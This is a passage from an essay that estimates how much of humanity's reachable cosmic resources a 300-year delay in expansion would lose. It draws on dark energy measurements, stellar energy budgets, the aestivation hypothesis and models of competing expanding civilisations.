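*ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that corrections to the supernova data have reduced the largest of those figures, 4.2σ, to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ, though it still calls the evidence convincing. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) adds a new measurement from hydrogen clouds in front of distant quasars. It finds a 2.7σ preference for changing dark energy using DESI and the microwave background, and 3.2σ when one of the revised supernova collections is added. The supernova collections now mostly agree, giving results from 3σ to 3.5σ. Other recent combinations of data give similar results, with 3.1σ in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through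 the DESI Portal* (2026) and 2.9σ in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026), which also mentions a group that finds no evidence of change.

Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret this. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, says in Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) that she is "very convinced" by the result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge is more confident that the interpretation is wrong than the DESI team is that the result isn't a fluke. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project with its own camera in Chile, also "don't quite fit" the standard theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

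A result near 3σ that depends on combining several kinds of observation justifies working out what would follow if it were true, but not discarding ΛCDM. More data will help. DESI has now observed 47 million galaxies and quasars. The full five-year analysis should appear in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report. Even so, DESI and the microwave background may not settle the question. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) projects only 3.9σ from those two sources, even after DESI's planned extension, and argues that reaching 5σ will take more supernovae.

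### What weakening dark energy would do to the loss

Weakening dark energy would make the fractional loss smaller. The affectable radius shrinks by one light year this year whatever dark energy does later, because the scale factor today is 1 in every model. But if the expansion accelerates less from now on, light leaving today gets further, so the affectable radius is larger and one light year is a smaller fraction of it.

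We can see the size of the effect by repeating Ord's integral with other values of *w*, each constant over time, and leaving his other numbers unchanged.

| Value of *w* | Affectable radius, in billions of light years | Fraction lost in the 300-year case |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 (dark energy strengthens) | 14.3 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| −1 (ΛCDM) | 16.5 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| −2/3 | 33 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
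| Above −1/3 | No limit | 0 |

The last row is the only one without an event horizon. If *w* is above −1/3, the expansion stops accelerating, and *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes that an event horizon exists only in an accelerating universe.

DESI's preferred formula, taken literally, leads to the outcome in that last row. With one of the original supernova collections, Abdul Karim and colleagues found *w*₀ ≈ −0.75 and *w*ₐ ≈ −0.86. If we project those values forward, the acceleration ends in about 5 billion years, when space has stretched by about 40%, and dark energy then fades away. *ΛCDM* (2025), a paper on the future of the standard model, describes a more extreme fit to the DESI data in which the acceleration has already stopped.

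We have little reason to trust the formula that far ahead. Astronomers chose it to summarise past observations with two numbers, and it makes *w* rise without limit as space grows. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) calls this long-run behaviour "odd" and looks for physical models that match the same history without it. Dark energy might weaken for a while and then settle at a lower constant density. There would then still be a limit to how far we could reach, but it would be more than 16.5 billion light years away. If the density never rises above its present value, the fraction lost to a 300-year delay can't be much more than the 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ that follows from ΛCDM.

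Dark energy that grew denser would raise the fraction of galaxies lost, though a *w* of −1.1 raises it only to 6.3 × 10⁻⁸. Ord warns that such a universe would end in a "Big Rip", in which the expansion tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. Schilling mentions the opposite possibility, a "Big Crunch", in which the expansion reverses and everything collapses. Either would give the future a fixed end, so the years lost to the regime would matter as well as the galaxies. For illustration, if the crunch came in 20 billion years, a 300-year delay would take up 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the time remaining, and a civilisation still expanding at a steady speed might lose about four times that fraction of its value.

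Delay would still waste resources even if there were no limit on how far a civilisation could travel. Ord points out that most matter may eventually decay, leaving little for a civilisation to use after a long enough journey, and that other civilisations would probably have claimed some regions first. The stars in every galaxy that remains within reach would also burn for an extra 300 years before anyone arrived to use their light.

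## Stars that burn while expansion is stalled

During a delay, stars in the galaxies that stay within reach keep turning hydrogen into light that escapes before anyone can use it. If a civilisation could only collect this light, 300 years of burning would remove about as large a share of the future as the lost galaxies do. If it could extract energy from the stars' mass in other ways, the share would be ten to a thousand or more times smaller.

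### What the Sun burns in 300 years

The Sun is a convenient example, but the waste would happen at other stars, because the regime blocks only expansion beyond the solar system and people could keep using the Sun's light.

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 3.6 × 10³⁶ joules over 300 years. It loses 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms in that time, by *E* = *mc*², which is about eight times the mass of the Earth's atmosphere. The table compares that loss with the energy that four technologies could get from the Sun.

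| Source of energy | What people would have to do | Share of the Sun's mass released as energy | Share lost in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight over 10 billion years | Surround the Sun with collectors | 0.07% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fusion of all its hydrogen | Take the Sun apart and fuse the gas in reactors | 0.5% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A black hole | Feed the Sun's matter into one and collect the glow | 5.7% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
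| All its mass | Convert matter entirely into energy | 100% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The first row covers the main sequence, the long stable period in which a star fuses hydrogen in its core. Using this energy requires the least technology, and a Dyson swarm like the one Armstrong and Sandberg proposed could collect the light. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star like the Sun radiates about 0.068% of its mass over its life. The Sun is already about 4.6 billion years old, so 300 years of sunlight at its present brightness is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ of the light still to come, a larger share than it is of the Sun's lifetime output.

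The Sun will leave most of its hydrogen unburned, because the gas in its outer layers doesn't mix with the core. Hydrogen makes up about 70% of the Sun's mass, and fusing it into helium converts about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Fusing all of it would therefore convert about 0.5% of the Sun's mass, releasing seven times as much energy as the Sun will radiate on the main sequence. People would need to lift gas off the Sun or stir fresh hydrogen into its core to use the hydrogen that would otherwise be left over.

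A black hole could release more energy from matter than fusion does. Gas near one usually spirals inwards through a disk, where friction makes it hot enough to glow. Around a non-spinning black hole, gas releases 5.7% of its mass as energy by the time it reaches the last stable orbit and falls in. Ord suggests that this might be a much better way to use a star than collecting its light, though he notes that it has its own engineering obstacles.

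The last row is a limit set by physics, and no known machine could turn ordinary matter entirely into energy. Reacting it with antimatter would, but making antimatter takes at least as much energy as the reaction gives back. In theory, a small black hole would radiate away whatever mass people fed into it, but nobody has observed that radiation.

Ord concludes that if a civilisation could harness any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, the starlight lost before it arrived would be insignificant. The table supports this conclusion only if that condition holds. A civilisation that could cross between galaxies could probably run fusion reactors, and fusion alone would shrink the loss to about a seventh. Power from black holes is more speculative.

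### From the Sun to all the stars

Most stars are smaller and dimmer than the Sun, but a few are far brighter, so we need to know how much light stars give out on average. The Galaxy And Mass Assembly survey (GAMA) has measured the light of more than 200,000 galaxies. Using that data, Driver, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)*, found that the universe now generates about 1.5 × 10³⁵ watts per cubic megaparsec, a cube about 3.3 million light years on each side. The figure covers ultraviolet to far infrared, so it includes starlight that dust has absorbed and re-emitted. A later paper from the survey, *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2022), puts the mass of the stars in the same volume at 297 million times the Sun's mass.

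Together, these figures mean that stars turn 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of their mass into radiation in 300 years. The Sun's figure is 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹, so stars on average give out about a third more light per kilogram than the Sun does. The shares lost in the last three rows of the table therefore rise by about a third.

For a civilisation that only collects starlight, the loss also depends on how much light stars have yet to emit. If stars radiate 0.068% of their mass over their lives, 300 years at the present rate uses up 4 × 10⁻⁸ of their lifetime output. That lifetime output includes light that existing stars have already emitted, so the loss could be a larger share of the light that remains.

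The rate at which starlight is fading gives a second estimate of the loss. Driver and colleagues found that the universe's energy output fell by 40% over the past 2.3 billion years, from 2.5 × 10³⁵ to 1.5 × 10³⁵ watts per cubic megaparsec. If output kept falling at the same percentage rate, all the starlight still to come would equal about 4.5 billion years of output at today's level, and a 300-year delay would use up 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ of it.

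That is probably too high, because starlight should fade more slowly in future. *Cosmic Star-Formation History* (Madau and Dickinson, 2014) reports that star formation peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang and has since fallen by a factor of 2.7 every 3.9 billion years. The universe's energy output is falling slightly more slowly, according to *Galaxy And Mass Assembly* (2017), because stars that formed earlier are still shining. The smallest red dwarfs are faint, but they will burn for trillions of years, so they could add a lot to the total.

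New stars probably won't add as much. *The impact of dark energy on galaxy formation* (2017) uses simulations that run past the present day and finds that dark energy noticeably affects star formation only after the universe has made most of its stars. Dark energy reduces the total number that ever form by about 15%. These results depend on black holes continuing to suppress star formation in large galaxies. In simulations without that effect, star formation picks up again once the universe is more than 15 billion years old.

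The measurements behind all these estimates could be wrong by more than their stated errors. Hegde, Furlanetto and Naoz (2026), in *Do we understand the star formation history of the universe?*, warn that widely used compilations of star formation rates may be biased. They also discuss evidence that earlier studies underestimated galaxies' stellar masses by a factor of 1.6 to 2. If the GAMA mass were too low by the same factor, the share of stellar mass burned in 300 years would fall from 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The comparison between technologies would not change, because they differ by much larger factors.

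Galaxies lose usable matter to black holes as well as to burning. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the gas that goes into new stars ends up in them. A galaxy that turns one Sun's mass of gas into stars each year would lose about 7.5 Suns' worth this way in 300 years. A civilisation might still extract energy from the black holes, but it could no longer build anything out of that matter.

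The stars also contain only a small part of the matter within reach. Sandberg and colleagues put the mass of the gas between galaxies at about 17 times that of the stars, and the mass of dark matter at about 100 times. A civilisation that could gather and fuse that gas would lose an even smaller share of its fuel to burning stars. Ord doubts that we can count on this, because the gas is so thinly spread and we have little idea how to use dark matter.

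### Collecting light from a growing sphere

The estimates so far treat each star separately. But a spreading civilisation keeps reaching new stars, so if it has a fixed end date, the flow model applies, with output rising as the cube of time.

Suppose its frontier moves outwards at a steady speed through space that isn't expanding. After *t* years the radius of the settled region is proportional to *t*, and its volume to *t*³. If every region gives out light at a constant rate, the light collected each year is also proportional to *t*³. Adding up all the years until an end date *T* gives

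∫ *t*³ d*t*, from 0 to *T*, = *T*⁴/4.

A civilisation that starts *d* years late but has the same end date collects (*T* − *d*)⁴/4. The share it loses is

1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)⁴ ≈ 4*d*/*T*.

A frontier moving at the speed of light travels for *R* years to reach its final distance of *R* light years, so the fraction lost per year of delay is 4/*R*. If *R* is 16.5 billion, the fraction lost in the 300-year case is 7.3 × 10⁻⁸, a third more than the 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ of galaxies lost under the 3/*R* rule.

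The rule doesn't automatically apply in our universe, where light approaches the 16.5-billion-light-year limit but never reaches it. It still works if starlight halves each time distances between galaxies double. After each doubling, the frontier takes twice as long to cross a light year of the comoving map, but the stars behind it give out half as much light, so the civilisation collects the same amount during the crossing. The rule gives a loss larger than 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ if starlight fades faster than that, and a smaller one if it fades more slowly.

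### Arriving more than 300 years late

Ships that leave 300 years apart arrive further apart than that, like the two flashes of light in the earlier example. To find the delay on arrival, let one ship leave now, at *t*₀, and arrive at *t*₁. Another leaves for the same galaxy 300 years later and arrives at *t*₁ + *δ*. Both cover the same comoving distance at the same constant speed, so

∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*), from *t*₀ to *t*₁ = ∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*), from *t*₀ + 300 to *t*₁ + *δ*.

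The two journeys overlap for most of the time, and the overlap contributes equally to both sides. Taking it away leaves only the first ship's 300-year head start on the left and the second ship's last *δ* years on the right. The scale factor barely changes during either period, so

300/*a*(*t*₀) = *δ*/*a*(*t*₁).

The scale factor today is 1, so the second ship arrives *δ* = 300 × *a*(*t*₁) years late, where *a*(*t*₁) is the factor by which space has stretched since departure.

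The table uses Ord's formula for the scale factor and his estimates of how long light would take to reach most of the galaxies within range.

| Years from now | Share of reachable galaxies that light has reached | Scale of space relative to today | Delay on arrival after a launch 300 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 50% | 6 | 1,800 years |
| 60 billion | 90% | 34 | 10,000 years |
| 100 billion | 99% | 345 | 100,000 years |

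We can check the formula with Ord's figures for a universe 150 billion years old. Space will then be 2,754 times its present scale, so the formula gives a delay of about 826,000 years for a ship arriving at that time.

Light leaving here at that date could cover only another 6.3 million light years of the comoving map, and this remaining range will shrink by one part in 17.3 billion a year. A flash sent 300 years late arrives when the remaining range has shrunk by another 300 light years, which takes 300 ÷ 6.3 million × 17.3 billion years, or about 824,000 years. The two answers agree to within the rounding of Ord's figures.

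A delay of 100,000 years on arrival would waste less starlight than its length suggests, because most of today's brighter stars will have burned out by then. A red dwarf that shines for a trillion years would lose only 10⁻⁷ of its lifetime output in that time. In the nearest galaxies, where many of today's bright stars would still be shining, the delay would be close to 300 years.

### When to add the losses together

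The loss of galaxies and the burning of stars sometimes add up, but it is easy to count the same loss twice.

A civilisation that uses stars as reactor fuel permanently loses 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the galaxies, and some of the fuel in the galaxies it still reaches has burned away. The two losses involve different matter, so we can add them. If fusion is the best it can do, the burning uses up about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the fuel, for a total loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Stars in distant galaxies burn for more than 300 extra years before anyone arrives, but they are also dimmer by then, so the total should be about right. If the civilisation can use all the mass in a star, the burning adds almost nothing to the loss of galaxies.

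A civilisation that lives on starlight loses galaxies and brightness together. Let *τ* be the time that starlight takes to fade by a factor of 2.7. If space expands exponentially, starting a year late leaves the civilisation with the same history a year later, but with every volume smaller by a fraction 3/*R*. The stars are also dimmer at each stage by a fraction 1/*τ*. The share lost for each year of delay is therefore about

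3/*R* + 1/*τ*.

If starlight keeps fading at its recent rate (*τ* = 4.5 billion years), a 300-year delay would forfeit about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the light the civilisation could ever collect. If starlight faded very slowly, the loss would be close to the 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ for galaxies alone. The 4/*R* rule gives a loss between these two, because it applies when *τ* equals the time light would take to cross *R* if space were not expanding.

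The 4/*R* rule already includes the 3/*R* for lost galaxies, so adding the two would count those galaxies twice. The same mistake can happen with the arrival delays in the table. Adding up the light wasted in every galaxy during its own delay of 1,800 or 100,000 years already gives the civilisation's whole loss of starlight. The galaxies that slip out of reach would have supplied almost no light, because the civilisation would have reached them only after nearly all their stars had gone out.

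Bostrom's count of lost lives also overlaps with these figures, because the wasted starlight is the energy those people would have lived on.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Some researchers think an advanced civilisation would do best to leave most of its energy unused for over a trillion years. If they are right, the civilisation might lose nothing by using that energy 300 years later.

Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy in which some animals pass a hot summer. They proposed it to explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have already spread through space and now be dormant until the universe cools.

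The argument rests on Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the cost of erasing information. Erasing one bit in surroundings at temperature *T* takes at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is a constant that relates temperature to energy. A computer could avoid most of this cost by performing only reversible steps, which erase nothing. But it would still make occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

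The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, and it cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, where faint radiation from the edge of the affectable universe will keep it. At that temperature, each joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could today, and the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would now.

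The practical gain would be much smaller. A computer heats up as it runs, so it would have to work extremely slowly to stay that cold. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation the size of a supercluster, running on a single watt, would settle at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, further cooling would no longer reduce errors, because particles would still move between states by quantum tunnelling. Space should reach 10⁻⁸ kelvin in around 270 billion years, when a joule would power about 270 million times as much computation as it does today.

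On this view, the regime's 300-year delay is about one five-billionth of the wait. A civilisation that planned to stay dormant for 1.4 trillion years could go dormant 300 years late and still start computing on time. Sandberg and colleagues also argue that burning stars waste little if a civilisation can turn mass into energy, since a star radiates less than a thousandth of its mass. If the waste were large, dormant civilisations would have had a reason to put out or enclose the stars, and astronomers would have seen the result.

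The aestivation hypothesis removes the loss from using resources later, but a civilisation would still have to claim those resources before going dormant, and it would lose the galaxies that recede out of reach during the delay. Computing would have been just as efficient in those galaxies as in the ones that remain, so the fractional loss would still be 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

Losing a thousand distant galaxies might hardly matter, however, to a civilisation that cares only about one enormous, connected computation. Computers in those galaxies would have to send their results before cosmic expansion cut them off, while space was still relatively warm. Ord estimates that even a billion distant galaxies might contribute only as much as a single galaxy could by waiting about 500 billion years.

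The benefits of waiting would not count in the regime's favour either, because a free civilisation could get them by settling the galaxies first and then waiting as long as it liked.

### The case against waiting

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation would not need to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing bits requires negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from the evenly mixed state in which nothing more can happen. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information at any temperature.

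The aestivation argument assumes that a computer has to release its waste heat into the radiation that fills space. Bennett and colleagues point out that the universe is full of other places to put it. Take two objects, one hotter than the other. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasing of bits and push the resulting entropy into the colder one. This can continue until the two temperatures are equal. If *S* is the objects' entropy at the start and *S*ₘₐₓ is their entropy once the temperatures are equal, both in units where *k* is 1, the number of bits they can erase is

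(*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*)/ln 2.

The temperature of space doesn't appear in the formula, so waiting for space to cool would not allow more erasures. A civilisation could therefore start computing now without giving up anything later.

The advantage of waiting would return once everything the civilisation controlled had reached the same temperature. Its only remaining source of power would then be the difference between its own matter and the colder sky. If that matter has temperature *T*ᵣ and the sky has temperature *T*, the number of bits it could erase is proportional to

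*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*).

For matter at 300 kelvin, a sky 1,000 times colder than today's would allow about 1,050 times as many erasures. A civilisation that used each small temperature difference as soon as it appeared would gain almost nothing after its first round. Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue that it wouldn't have to wait if there was matter it didn't yet control. It could use some of that matter to build a large insulated box that trapped some of the sky's radiation. The trapped radiation would be colder than the civilisation's own matter, so an engine running on the difference could erase bits straight away and push the entropy into the box instead of the open sky.

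Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his team's argument fairly. Their criticism of it seems right for the universe as it is now, with hot stars shining into a cold sky. They are less sure about the far future, because their model assumes the sky can absorb unlimited heat. If it can't, they say, both the original argument and their reply might fail.

If Bennett and colleagues are right, the stars that burn during the regime's 300 years use up negentropy that people could otherwise have used immediately. They don't estimate how quickly the universe is losing it, so their argument gives no new figure for the loss caused by the delay. They do conclude that the cooling of space gives a civilisation an additional reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even cold, burned-out matter. On that view, a galaxy that becomes unreachable is a loss even if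 all its stars would have gone out before anyone arrived.

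## Space that other civilisations might claim first

A civilisation that starts late loses galaxies to the expansion of space, and it might also lose them to other civilisations. If some are already spreading, a 300-year delay gives them more time to settle places that we would otherwise have reached first. In the best-known models of this competition, the delay would reduce the space we could settle by around one part in a million. That is a larger loss than in an empty universe, but still very small.

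### Civilisations that grow like bubbles

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, modelled life spreading through the universe as bubbles form and grow when a substance changes phase. In his model, civilisations appear at random places and times. Each sends self-copying probes in every direction at a fixed fraction of the speed of light and keeps whatever it reaches first, so its territory is a sphere that grows until it meets another.

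Olson allows that most civilisations might stay at home, since they would take up too little space to obstruct those that expand. He assumes that expanding civilisations reach the limits of technology before they set out, so no latecomer is advanced enough to take territory from them.

Over billions of years, an early start matters a great deal. In Olson's baseline scenario, where probes travel at half the speed of light, a very early civilisation ends up with hundreds of times as much space as one that sets out today. The later civilisation gets, on average, about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster, or about 1/65,000 of the volume that light leaving now could reach. Olson chose this scenario for its convenient timescales, not because he thought it the most likely.

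Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, reduced the model to two unknowns: the speed of expansion *f*, as a fraction of the speed of light, and the rate *α* at which expanding civilisations appear. The share of the universe that nobody has claimed yet is

e^(−*α* *f*³ *s*),

where *s* is a number that Olson calculates from the history of planet formation and the expansion of space. The speed is cubed because each territory is a sphere. He thinks we can estimate *f* to within a factor of ten, but *α* is uncertain over many orders of magnitude.

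Olson sets an upper limit on *α* by considering when civilisations like ours would arise. If *α* were very high, nearly all of them would have arisen before us, while there was still unclaimed space. His limit is the value of this rate at which expanding civilisations would already hold 63% of all galaxies. At that value, we would be among the last 7–10% of civilisations to arise somewhere no expanding civilisation had reached.

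The fact that we see no other civilisations is good evidence against slowly expanding rivals but weak evidence against fast ones. We can see an expanding civilisation only if its light has reached us and its ships haven't, and fast ships arrive soon after the light. Olson's formula gives the chance that we would see at least one such civilisation if half the universe were occupied: a 99% chance if they expanded at half the speed of light, a 23% chance at 90% of light speed, and a 2% chance at 99% of light speed.

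### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) also models expanding civilisations as growing spheres, but estimates how common they are from the date humanity appeared. The paper calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and gives up territory only to another grabby civilisation.

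It is puzzling that we are here so early. The smallest stars can shine for trillions of years, so most of the time in which life could evolve may still lie ahead. Our early arrival is more puzzling if evolution required several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life, and nearly all advanced life should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future.

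Hanson and colleagues calculate that if advanced life requires six hard steps and planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we would be in the earliest 1% of advanced life. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would be in roughly the earliest 10%. They explain this by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space for new ones to arise in, so any civilisation that does arise in empty space must be early.

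One of the model's three inputs is the number of hard steps, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from gaps in Earth's history. If life got through *n* hard steps by luck within Earth's habitable window of about 5.4 billion years, each step, and the time left over at the end, should take about 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years on average. Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, which suggests about four steps, while the roughly 0.4 billion years life took to appear suggests about twelve. They use six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

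They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that today is a typical date for one to start. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no alien territory. If grabby civilisations expanded at less than about a third of the speed of light, we would probably see their territories in our sky, looking much larger than the full moon, so they conclude that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

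With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants set out soon, they could meet another such civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

### How much territory a late start gives away

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (Ord 2023) compares ways of changing the long-term future, including bringing progress forward. In a comment on the work, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that the estimated loss of one part in five billion a year to cosmic expansion would be too low if the grabby aliens model were right. He calculated that if we would meet such aliens in about a billion years, each year of delay would lose about a millionth of the resources within reach. A 1,000-year delay would then lose 0.1% of the future's value, and the 300-year case 0.03%.

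Ord replied with a much lower figure. He assumed that civilisations expand at a fraction *f* of the speed of light, arise an average of *D* light years apart, and permanently keep what they reach first. A year's delay then loses about 3*f*/*D* of the resources. If neighbours are a billion light years apart and expand at close to the speed of light, that is about one part in 300 million. He called the calculation off-the-cuff, but the formula is easy to derive.

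Suppose a neighbour *D* light years away sets out on the same day as us and at the same speed. The two frontiers meet halfway, *D*/2 light years from home. If we leave a year late, the neighbour has already covered *f* light years, which leaves a gap of *D* − *f* for the two of us to divide equally. Our share now ends at (*D* − *f*)/2, so the boundary has moved towards us by *f*/2 light years. As a fraction of our original radius, that is

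(*f*/2) ÷ (*D*/2) = *f*/*D*.

If we have neighbours at about that distance on every side, we lose three times this fraction of our volume, or 3*f*/*D*. The formula holds in expanding space if *D* is a comoving distance, because the neighbours gain their head start this year, while the scale factor is still 1.

If our neighbours were a billion light years away, we would lose 300 × 3 ÷ 1 billion, or 9 × 10⁻⁷, of our territory through a 300-year delay. To lose 0.1%, we would have to delay for more than 300,000 years.

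Ord pointed out that MacAskill's figure would require neighbours only about 3 million light years away, not much further than Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. At the galaxy density used earlier, galaxies are about 10 million light years apart on average, so there would have to be dozens of expanding civilisations per galaxy. With that many, we would be very unlikely to find ourselves in unclaimed space. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) calculates that half the universe would already be full if just one galaxy in a million had produced a civilisation that expanded at a tenth of the speed of light.

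MacAskill doesn't show his working, but his own premise leads to a figure close to Ord's. If the frontiers meet in *M* years, each has travelled about *fM* light years, so *D* = 2*fM*. Ord's formula then becomes

3*f*/(2*fM*) = 3/(2*M*).

The speed of expansion cancels out, so the fraction of space lost per year of delay depends only on the time until the civilisations meet. If they meet in a billion years, each year of delay loses 1.5 billionths of the space, which is nearly 700 times smaller than a millionth. The stretching of space changes the fraction by less than a tenth for meetings within 2 billion years.

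The same formula gives the loss from a 300-year delay for each meeting time in the grabby aliens model. The table covers two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues simulated, and also includes the figures from the exchange between Ord and MacAskill.

| Scenario | Years until the first meeting | Fraction lost in the 300-year case |
|---|---|---|
| Six hard steps, half the speed of light: middle half of civilisations | 490 million to 2.2 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
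| Twelve hard steps, three-quarters of the speed of light: middle half of civilisations | 190 million to 880 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Six hard steps: the 1% with the closest neighbours | under 19 million | over 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Twelve hard steps: the 1% with the closest neighbours | under 6 million | over 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ord's example, with neighbours a billion light years away | 500 million | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
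| MacAskill's millionth a year | 1.5 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Most of these loss estimates are probably a little too high, because they are calculated as if every neighbour were as close as the nearest one. Even at these figures, only a small minority of the simulated civilisations would lose as much as MacAskill suggested.

### A larger share of a much smaller total

Rivals increase the fraction lost to delay mainly by shrinking the total we could settle. In Ord's example, our share would be a sphere about 500 million light years in radius, containing some 470,000 galaxies. A 300-year delay would lose us 9 × 10⁻⁷ of them, which is less than half a galaxy on average. With no rivals, the same delay would put about a thousand galaxies out of reach.

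Very distant neighbours would even reduce the fraction we lose by delaying. With no neighbours, a year's delay moves the limit of our reach inwards by *f* light years. A boundary with a neighbour moves only half as far, because we and the neighbour each cover half of the gap the delay leaves. If our neighbours were more than 16.5 billion light years away, which is Ord's limit on how far light leaving now can reach, but still close enough to meet us, they would take the most distant galaxies whether or not we delayed. We would then lose less than 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ of what remained through the 300-year delay.

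### Whether anyone else is expanding

In his reply to MacAskill, Ord said he thought we were more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. Hanson and colleagues reach a different answer largely because they think our early arrival needs explaining, an assumption critics have questioned.

Kipping reports that a 2025 paper by Mills and colleagues strongly challenged the hard-steps account of evolution. If the steps were less hard, long-lived planets would lose much of their advantage, and the date at which we appeared would be less surprising. That date would also be less surprising if planets around small stars were bad for life, perhaps because flares strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection to small stars assumes life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered in deep oceans, where most of the proposed problems would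 hardly matter. The reply is fair, but nobody knows whether an ocean planet can produce a civilisation that builds spacecraft.

Another objection comes from *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), which argues that machines might spread without leaving signs as obvious as galaxy-wide energy use. If so, the empty sky is weaker evidence that no one is expanding nearby. Hanson and colleagues accept that if alien territory looks only subtly different, we can't infer that aliens expand fast from not having noticed any. Slower neighbours would have to be closer to meet us at the same date, but the loss from a delay would be the same, because it depends only on the time until the meeting.

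Hanson and colleagues also admit that their model is probably too simple. It spreads civilisations evenly through space, although galaxies cluster, and it approximates the universe's expansion with a formula that leaves out its recent acceleration.

Kipping's model assumes a constant rate at which galaxies produce expanding civilisations, an expansion speed and an earliest date at which they can appear, and it leaves out the hard steps. Its threshold of one galaxy in a million assumes that civilisations expand at a tenth of the speed of light and could appear from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough to fill half the universe.

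These thresholds are close to the rates at which we would have the universe to ourselves. At the galaxy density that Kipping uses, the affectable universe contains about 5 billion galaxies, so one in a billion means about five expanding civilisations in a region of that size. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can reach a thousandth as many galaxies, so the threshold of one in a million again gives about five. If the true rate were ten times lower, we would probably have no rival within reach. Our uncertainty about the rate covers many orders of magnitude, so the rate is unlikely to fall within that single factor of ten. It is more likely that other civilisations have already claimed nearly everything or that no others will arrive.

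Since nobody has claimed our own galaxy, it is tempting to conclude that nobody else is coming. Whether that follows depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers dispute. Kipping compares two rules:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. Observers like us can only live in unclaimed space, however little of it is left, so finding ourselves there says almost nothing about how full the universe is.
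- Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. A very low rate means few civilisations ever arise, while a very high one leaves them nowhere to arise. Kipping finds that the number is greatest when the universe is about 63% full, the same share as at Olson's ceiling.

The second rule therefore favours the crowded universe that the grabby aliens model describes. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) adopts this rule when considering what fraction of civilisations at our stage go on to expand. Kipping stresses that there is no settled theory of how to reason about such questions. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) uses a model like Olson's and acknowledges that the model is consistent with there being no expanding civilisations.

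On the total view, the chance that we are alone makes little difference unless it is extremely small. Suppose there is a 50% chance that we are alone, with 20 billion galaxies in reach, and a 50% chance that we have neighbours as in Ord's example, with 470,000 in reach. The first possibility accounts for nearly all the galaxies we can expect to reach and nearly all those we can expect to lose. Dividing the expected loss by the expected total gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, the same as if we were certainly alone. With only a 1% chance of being alone, the result is still 5.7 × 10⁻⁸. It gets close to the 9 × 10⁻⁷ of the crowded universe only if the chance is well below one in ten thousand.

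### Whether space that others use is lost

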